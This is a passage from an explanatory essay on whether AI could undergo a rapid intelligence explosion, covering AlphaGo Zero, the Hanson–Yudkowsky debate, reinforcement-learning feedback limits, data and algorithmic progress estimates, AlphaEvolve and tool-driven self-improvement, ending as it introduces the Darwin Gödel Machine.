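AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play as many. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 specialised chips to its opponent's 48. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that were new to professionals. But it learned only late in training to read "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

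Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of training. In Go, at least, training on human games helped the network improve faster at first but made it a weaker player in the end.

AlphaGo Zero still started with some knowledge. Its developers gave it the complete rules, a scoring method, a network suited to the grid of the board, and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. The rules alone determine the best move in every position, so a computer with unlimited computing power could work out that move without playing any games. The 4.9 million games turned computing power into knowledge that a real machine could use.

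In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, humanity's accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains in AI because any newcomer would have to acquire it piece by piece. AlphaGo Zero was trained without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors. It was also simpler than they were, and it came from one laboratory rather than a market of firms supplying specialised parts. Computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky concluded that one doesn't even need self-improvement "to get things that look like FOOM".

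He expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He answered that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone making this objection, he argued, had to assume that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn even for an AI that fits centuries of human learning into three days. He wanted people to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

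Hanson replied that he had never denied rapid progress on narrow tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and powerful tool. He was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He inferred from experience with software that most problems need complicated combinations of many tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems with broad abilities.

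Language models have since provided evidence that partly supports both sides. A fairly simple design can handle law, programming and poetry, which counts against Hanson's expectation of many specialised tools. But these models owe much of their breadth to accumulated human writing, which AlphaGo Zero's success had suggested AI might not need.

Network design also contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength, so its success does not show that data alone drives progress. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Two changes to the design each raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, so the better design would beat the older one almost every time, even with the same data.

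Self-play works only where a computer can simulate the consequences of an action exactly and tell who has won. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of self-driving cars, which also improved through repeated cycles of driving and learning. This took decades rather than hours because safety and practical considerations limit the speed of each cycle.

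### What a pass or a fail can teach

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker applies part of this method to language models. The model attempts a task, a program returns "pass" or "fail", and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *CLIPO* (2026) gives as examples of checkers tests that run a piece of code and programs that decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. In *ReSyn* (2026), machines also build the practice tasks and their checkers.

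Each result contains very little information. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, a result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is exactly 1 when p is one half, about 0.08 when the model passes one attempt in a hundred, and zero when it always passes or always fails. Self-play benefits from this automatically, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half. (AlphaGo Zero also received more than one bit per game, since it learned from the search probabilities at every move.)

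How much a model can learn from a checker in a year depends on how fast the checker returns results. A company that runs a thousand tasks at a time, all year round, would get more results from a faster checker.

| | Tasks that take one week | Checks that take ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Results per year | 52,000 | about 3.2 billion |
| Bits per year if half the attempts pass | 52,000 | about 3.2 billion |
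| Bits per year if 1 in 100 passes | about 4,200 | about 255 million |

The company would have to run about 60 million week-long tasks at once to learn as many bits from them as from ten-second checks. Mathematics and code therefore have a large advantage over research management, medicine or law. A computer can check a proof or run a test in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research plan succeeded. A self-improving AI could become an excellent programmer long before it got much practice at choosing which projects to pursue.

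Even the fast checks provide little information compared with pretraining. In pretraining, a model that chooses among 65,000 possible tokens can learn up to 16 bits from each one, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single bit. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

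Reinforcement learning's success is therefore puzzling, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. Some people conclude that it can only bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers another partial explanation. Most of the many bits in a human demonstration concern wording and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right, while a pass/fail result contains at most one bit, all of it about success. Rare successes are also especially informative. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the checker provides about ten bits by picking out the successful attempt.

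The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this can continue cheaply. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model as much as giving it 100 times as much computing when it answers. He thinks the recent gains were affordable only because companies started with very little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

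Richer feedback could ease the shortage of bits. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a written comment of 1,024 tokens could carry up to about 17,600. A comment would reach that maximum only if every string of tokens were equally likely, and even a long comment can be wrong.

The number of bits a system receives does not measure how much useful knowledge it gains. A record of coin tosses contains one bit per toss and teaches nothing. An encrypted message may contain the answer to an important question but be useless without the key. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) makes a related distinction between the information a system receives and the information it can use. A billion checks of similar algebra problems may mostly repeat one lesson, while a single week-long experiment may settle a question that no amount of algebra could. The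 experiment also produces detailed measurements as well as a verdict. The table shows how fast a checker can return verdicts, but not how much they improve the model.

### Would a shortage of data stop an explosion?

Transformer presents the case that a data shortage would delay an intelligence explosion by years. Forethought's essay, published on 8 September 2026, answers most of the same objections and concludes that the shortage would slow an explosion but not prevent it. The two disagree more about what happens after AI can do AI research than about the period before.

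Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that take experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

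Forethought largely accepts this for the period before AI matches human researchers. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. If that continues, companies may need separate training data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation. Forethought's confident claims are about the intelligence explosion that would follow that automation.

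One objection to such an explosion is that AI has improved by training on ever more data, which cannot continue. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't need a growing supply of data. Researchers can test a hundred algorithms on the same data. But some better algorithms show their advantage only in larger training runs. Forethought classifies this as a shortage of compute and concedes that it could halve r and might block an explosion altogether.

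Improving training data gets harder once AI is better than the best human experts. Until then, companies can filter out bad examples or hire better experts, but afterwards AI has to produce better examples itself. Forethought believes it could do this by thinking longer about each problem and by setting tasks that are easier to check than to solve.

New inventions would cause a further delay that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand today's AI techniques partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invents a better technique, no such material exists yet. A few papers by the AI would not be enough, since current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. An AI could therefore match human researchers on the old technique but fall behind them on its own invention. It could write a large body of teaching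 material, or future models could learn from fewer examples, but either would take effort that today's research doesn't require.

Forethought mainly argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. If the lack of human data makes every step 50 percent longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. In the research model with r at 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency would take about 11 months instead of 7.5, and each would still take about 7 percent less time than the last.

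This depends on the handicap staying the same. If it grew by slightly more than 7 percent with every doubling, progress would slow instead. That could happen if good work became harder to check as it moved further beyond human understanding. Forethought expects the handicap to be roughly constant but has no measurements from above human level. It points out that data in some fields have already come close to the level of top experts, and that progress there may not have slowed.

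Transformer and Forethought disagree most about the rest of the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Other sceptics argue that models cannot produce realistic data about messy situations until they understand them, and cannot understand them without that data. Forethought answers that an intelligence explosion would first produce an algorithm that learns from about as few examples as a person does. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both. Similarly, a learning method developed on digital tasks could transfer to physical ones even though the skills themselves would not.

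If so, a thousand people in each occupation could record their work for four months and supply about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer that could sell the resulting system to their competitors. Forethought expects high prices and exclusive contracts to overcome most of this resistance, and it guesses AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This answer depends on the new learning algorithm. Forethought admits it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from limited data during training, although it considers several routes to human-level learning promising.

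Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. Even if it is right, the months of recording and negotiation count against Yudkowsky's original picture of a rise to general superiority within weeks or hours. A company might get far ahead in AI research alone, but to master most other work it would need data from the people and firms that do it.

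### How much a mind can infer from little data

A sufficiently intelligent system might need far less data than is assumed in any of these estimates. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though he did not claim that three frames would prove it. Three frames are the minimum needed to notice that the apple is speeding up.

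*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that data can lack the answer to a question, however intelligent the reasoner. If someone says they have three siblings, the first a brother and the second a sister, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. Three pictures of an apple are likewise compatible with countless laws of physics.

The essay's main point is that data can contain an answer that would take too long to compute. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through two hundred cities, but trying every route would take longer than the universe will last. Cryptography also depends on answers that the data imply but nobody can feasibly compute. A mind can take shortcuts only if it already has useful knowledge, which must come from earlier learning or from its design. The essay concludes that training any AI will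 be slow and need a lot of data.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Approximate methods can find routes through millions of cities that are probably within 2 or 3 percent of the shortest, and an approximate answer is often good enough. A limit on the speed of learning is also weak evidence against foom unless the limit is close to human speed, and the essay doesn't show that it is. Nor would an AI start from three pictures, because it would already have most of what people have written.

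A more important question is whether the missing knowledge follows from what the AI already has. Transformer notes that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, because a drug's effect on ageing doesn't follow from existing knowledge. The best move in Go follows from the rules, and AlphaGo Zero found strong moves through computing alone. Much of AI research is closer to Go, since the result of a training run follows from the program, the training examples and the random numbers it uses. But nobody knows how to work out that result without running the program, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed less than half a second for each move.

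## Algorithms and built-in assumptions as the driver

Two systems can learn different things from the same training examples, because each one's learning algorithm has its own built-in assumptions about cases the examples don't cover. If someone found much better assumptions, an AI could learn far more from the data and chips its owner already had, without waiting for new examples or factories. This is the main reason to think that algorithms could drive foom.

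### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner sees three measurements: y is 1 when x is 1, 2 when x is 2, and 3 when x is 3. The rule y = x fits them. So does

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the product is zero at all three points. At x = 4, however, the first rule predicts 4 and the second predicts 10. Most people would bet on 4 because the first rule is simpler, but nothing in the measurements favours simple rules. That preference is an inductive bias, and it comes from the learner. A fourth measurement, with y = 4 at x = 4, would rule out the second rule, but multiplying the product by (x − 4) gives a new rival that fits all four.

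Without built-in assumptions, or bias, a learner can't conclude anything about cases it hasn't seen. For example, if a learner knows the answers to six of eight yes-or-no questions, the other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Any guess for one of those two questions is right in two of the four combinations. If all four combinations are equally likely, the six known answers don't help. Mathematicians have proved general versions of this result, called "no free lunch" theorems.

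A learner with the right built-in assumptions, or bias, needs less data. Someone who assumes that the points lie on a straight line needs only two exact points to find it. Someone who also allows cubic curves needs four, and no finite number is enough for someone who allows any curve. But an assumption helps only if it matches the world, because someone who insists on a straight line will never learn a curve, however many points they see. Many image-recognition networks, for example, assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, so they don't need separate examples of a cat in every corner.

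### How little data people need

A learner's *sample efficiency* is how little data it needs to become competent in a field. People are far more sample-efficient than current models. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by their early teens, while the leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. Comparing word and token counts is a little unfair to the models, because a child also learns from years of sight, sound and touch and can test guesses by acting on them. But that doesn't explain how a student learns law from a few shelves of books.

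An algorithm that learned as well as people do would loosen the limits that data place on self-improvement. If a new algorithm needed a thousandth as many results, 52 week-long tasks would teach it as much as 52,000 teach a current model. A company could run the algorithm on its existing chips and train it on text it already had. The resulting system might then find an even better algorithm.

The human brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, and the size of the genome limits how much of it can be inherited. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6.2 billion bits in total, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit of genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection separately, and must instead contain rules for growing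 a brain and for learning from experience.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed human babies in their debate, and the example fits either side's view. Those who think architecture matters most can argue that a baby is a good design that needs only raw sensory data to develop an adult mind. Those who think content matters most can credit the great deal of content a baby inherits, such as reflexes, appetites and an interest in faces, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

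The size of the genome isn't enough to decide between these views. The genome's 775 megabytes could hold about 130 million words of plain text, or more than a thousand long novels. Much of the genome is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain, but even a tenth of it would leave room for plenty of inherited content. A small design can also be hard to find, just as a ten-character password takes up only ten bytes but can take a very long time to guess.

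### Byrnes's case for a sudden new paradigm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) is the most detailed recent argument for an algorithm-driven foom. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, believes that language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, built on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

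Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The whole brain design fits in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one important learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

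A system built on such an algorithm wouldn't need a separate research project for each new job. People get better at operating a new remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes expects one AI design to learn robotics, industrial design or anything else in the same way.

He also makes three estimates that lead to a sudden rise:

- **Compute.** Training a human-level system from scratch would take about as much hardware as one consumer gaming chip, and about a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022.
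- **Research.** Between 0 and 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. The widely read forecast *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.
- **Time.** The new approach would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

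Byrnes defends the second estimate, the most surprising one, by comparing two ways of learning. Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but stops helping near the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Children can even create a language this way. Those who developed Nicaraguan Sign Language had grown up without a grammatical language to copy. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep such a system from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from doing impressive work, so most of the difficulty would be over by the time it looked promising.

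This version of foom doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI doing AI research, because an AI that good at research would already have the same general competence in every other field. Recursive self-improvement would only speed up a rise in capability that the new algorithm had started.

### Would a new paradigm arrive suddenly?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on Byrnes's essay that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters of chips, long before anyone could train it on a gaming chip. He expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear more than a year before that point. The new paradigm might speed up progress, but it would be part of an existing trend.

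Greenblatt also denies that a simple core leads to fast development. He says a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from the basic idea to present systems took many years of research. He sees no reason why developers couldn't add imitation of human text to a brain-like algorithm, which would make early versions useful sooner and at a lower level of ability.

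He also reads the record of Go differently. From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, he estimates that ten times as much computing raised its skill by two to four standard deviations of the human range. At that rate, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing. Once AI systems match the best people, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that slower rate, the same improvement in Go would take almost 40,000 times as much computing.

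Byrnes anticipated part of this reply. He argues that a gradual rise requires an obstacle that takes years to remove and that, in the meantime, prevents superintelligence but still allows the system to do impressive things. He can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, since an early brain-like system might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, and closing that gap would take a lot of research.

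Evolution somewhat supports Greenblatt's view. It usually keeps changes that help immediately, so the parts of the human learning algorithm were probably useful before the whole was complete. But a person copying the brain might assemble the parts in a different order and see almost nothing work until the last one was in place.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that AI may need a new paradigm but doubts that this means either a long delay or a jump. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important successor within three years and 50 percent within nine. Alexander thinks the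 successor would most likely continue progress from where language models had stopped, at the same rate.

The formula is only a starting guess, since it uses no information about what researchers are working on. Alexander also notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. This makes a jump more plausible than he suggests, because the chips would already be in place for the next paradigm. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm needs only a thousandth of the computing, those chips could run a very large number of copies or experiments from the first day.

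The dispute therefore depends on whether an incomplete version of the new algorithm would be useful. The brain is good evidence that a much more sample-efficient learner can exist, but it provides little evidence about how far the last step is from the one before. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a judgement that nobody can check until the paradigm appears.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

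Researchers usually measure progress in AI algorithms by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the main estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute needed in pretraining to predict text equally well | 3-fold (range 1.5 to 64) |
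| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Compute needed for the same general capability, judged from many tests | 6-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | Compute a later developer needs to match a level that others have already reached | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the method |

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The higher figure is in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and the lower one is the median of his trend lines. He forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

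His figures are about *catch-up* progress, not progress at the frontier. A later developer can copy published methods and train a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. In an early case of this technique, known as *distillation*, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Foom requires progress at the frontier, which distillation doesn't provide.

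All the estimates rest on thin data. A trend line through a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models would imply a fivefold improvement in training efficiency every month, or about 240-million-fold a year. The 2024 estimate also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI puts the rate at around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

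If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that gain. There are two proposed explanations, and both imply that algorithms drive progress less steadily than the headline rates suggest.

### Old ideas on bigger computers

The first explanation is that a few old ideas became more valuable as companies used more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed common improvements from a model, one at a time or together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient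 as an LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's lead grew with scale. In models like these, the error that training can remove falls with compute C roughly as C^(−b), where a larger b means faster improvement. Let b be the transformer's exponent and a the LSTM's smaller one. To match an LSTM that uses compute C, the transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(a/b). Its advantage therefore grows as

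C^(1 − a/b)

If a were three quarters of b, for instance, a hundredfold increase in compute would roughly triple the advantage without any new ideas.

A second change, in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, also mattered more at scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with a model named Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The 2020 approach did little harm to small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

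Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7.
- All the improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute about 2.6.

On a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally, the first two account for 88 percent of the gain. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with nearly threefold in the 2024 estimate for the same period.

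The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. If a company trains ever larger transformers of the same modern type, their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with a plain transformer, they stay twice as efficient at every size, so the rate of progress is zero. Both calculations are correct, but only the second reflects the absence of any new discovery.

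Much of the past gain in software efficiency came from growing computing budgets, so AI researchers trying to drive a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would miss out on that part. Epoch AI notes two opposite effects on r, the returns to research. Software seems to improve faster than the threefold rate behind many estimates of r, which would raise it, but some of that improvement came from scale rather than research, which would lower it. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but still gave a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year about a 15 percent chance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the same pattern can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

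The evidence for Gundlach and colleagues' result is weak, though. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the trend across several orders of magnitude of computing. They also concede that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. If the result holds, progress in learning algorithms has come mostly from rare, large steps. That fits Byrnes's expectation of a sudden new paradigm better than a steady loop of small improvements, but the transformer architecture is only one example of such a step, which is too few to show how often they occur.

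### Better data counted as better algorithms

The second explanation is that much of the measured progress came from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares two models that anyone can download. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while the later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. Millidge relies on experience in the field rather than on a measurement.

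Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a representative training recipe and a representative public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data made training 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, a gain of about 51 percent a year. The newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe did, or about 24 percent a year. Together they improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate figures would give.

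Tests on small models may exaggerate the importance of data, because small models have little capacity to spare for useless text. Patel and Han also point out that the main benefit of better algorithms may have been to make very large training runs possible, which tests on small models can't show. And which data counts as better depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that added medical papers, legal opinions and program code, scored much worse than models trained on an older set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly tested ordinary English prose.

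Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from public evidence. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible.

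Byrnes's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* excludes some important inventions. One reader objected in a comment that reinforcement learning with automatic checkers should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. Byrnes puts such methods in a separate category because, he argues, they can't easily be expressed as savings in compute. Patel and Han likewise warn that their results cover only pretraining, while many recent gains came from reinforcement learning.

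The line between data and algorithms depends partly on how improvements are classified. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data as algorithmic progress. The Chinchilla correction was a discovery about how much text to use, and the best recent text collections are good because a trained program picked out useful pages. A better inductive bias also reduces the amount of data a model needs. For a self-improvement loop, it matters more whether an AI can make the improvement with what its company already has. An AI can try a hundred web-page filters and keep the one that trains the best model, but interviewing surgeons requires people outside the company. Data improvements that an AI can make in-house could speed up along with AI research, as Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han, although there is a limit to how much filtering the same web pages can help.

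### AlphaEvolve

AI systems have already improved some of the algorithms that AI runs on. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with a form of artificial evolution. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes to the working program, and the scoring program tests each new version. AlphaEvolve stores the best versions and gives them to the models to improve further.

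Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one important operation in the training of Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training process by 1 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

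The Gemini result is a real but very small case of recursion, because AlphaEvolve slightly reduced the training time of the kind of model it runs on. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a 1 percent reduction equals about three days of progress at that rate. The 23 percent gain shortened training by only 1 percent because the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

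Such savings are also limited. Byrnes points out that no code can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity, so a company that already uses 40 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.5. And faster multiplication doesn't change the model's inductive bias, so the model learns the same things from the same data in less time.

AlphaEvolve's method could in principle also search for better learning algorithms. The scoring program would then have to train a model with each candidate, which takes far longer than timing a multiplication. Small training runs might also select the wrong algorithm, because one that does worse than its rivals at small scale could overtake them at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues warn.

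## Tools for thinking and tools for acting on the world

An AI can also get more done with better tools, even if its training data and learning algorithm stay the same. Some tools help it think. A memory file lets an agent pick up a long task where it left off, and a calculator program does its arithmetic without mistakes. Other tools, called *effectors*, let an AI change the outside world. These include online services, laboratories and robots. An agent can rewrite its memory system in minutes, but it can't finish a chemistry experiment faster than the reactions run.

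### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with tools rather than AI. In the opening chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, a venture capitalist receives a business plan from an imaginary company named UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. Tool A helps to make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. The company plans to improve them in private over many rounds, selling at most a few minor patents, and to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

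Hanson asked what could persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but the bursts usually end quickly. By his count, only three bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, and he then led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Despite this rare head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

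Hanson concluded that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have changed much. He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

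Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". Cutting and pasting makes it easier to type up an argument, but the argument comes from processes in the brain that the writer can neither observe nor edit. Yudkowsky thought that a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point per click might have been different. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from using a typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. One science-fiction author told Yudkowsky that he had gone back to his typewriter because he was tempted to polish too much on a word processor. Engelbart had also designed for users as clever as himself, and no software could make the average user that clever.

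Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because gains can compound only if they are used to make still better tools.

### How much of the work a tool improves

Yudkowsky also argued that Engelbart failed because a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a single system. A 50 percent gain in a part that makes up 5 percent of performance adds 2.5 percent to the whole, while the same gain in a part that makes up half adds 25 percent.

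This share also affects whether the gains build on one another. Suppose that whenever a team becomes 1 percent more productive, it can make its tools 1 percent better. If the tools help with half of its work, an initial productivity gain of 25 percent leads to another 12.5 percent, then 6.25 percent, and the total approaches 50 percent. If they help with 5 percent of the work, the same initial improvement in the tools raises productivity by 2.5 percent at first and about 2.6 percent in total. In this simple case, the multiplication factor k equals the share of the work that the tools improve, so the gains die out unless the tools improve all of it. If a 1 percent productivity gain instead made the tools 2 percent better, k would reach 1 if the tools helped with half of the work.

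Yudkowsky suggested judging how strong such a loop is in practice by imagining a sudden change in the tools. If engineers at the chipmaker Intel in 2008 had to work on computers from 1998, he guessed, chip capacity would double every 19 months instead of every 18. If they received sealed computers from 2018, it would double every 17 months, though he admitted that he had never worked at Intel. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips, chips from six doublings in the future would make them think 64 times as fast. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had drawn no clear line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one, and said he did not see how to draw one in a realistic model.

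Yudkowsky conceded that UberTool would be a different case if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the work. Coding agents come closer to that than Engelbart's tools did, because the model that uses the tools can also write them.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent to improve its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice nobody can supply such proofs. For example, a new testing tool may help one agent and confuse another. Zhang and colleagues instead tested each change, in the following steps.

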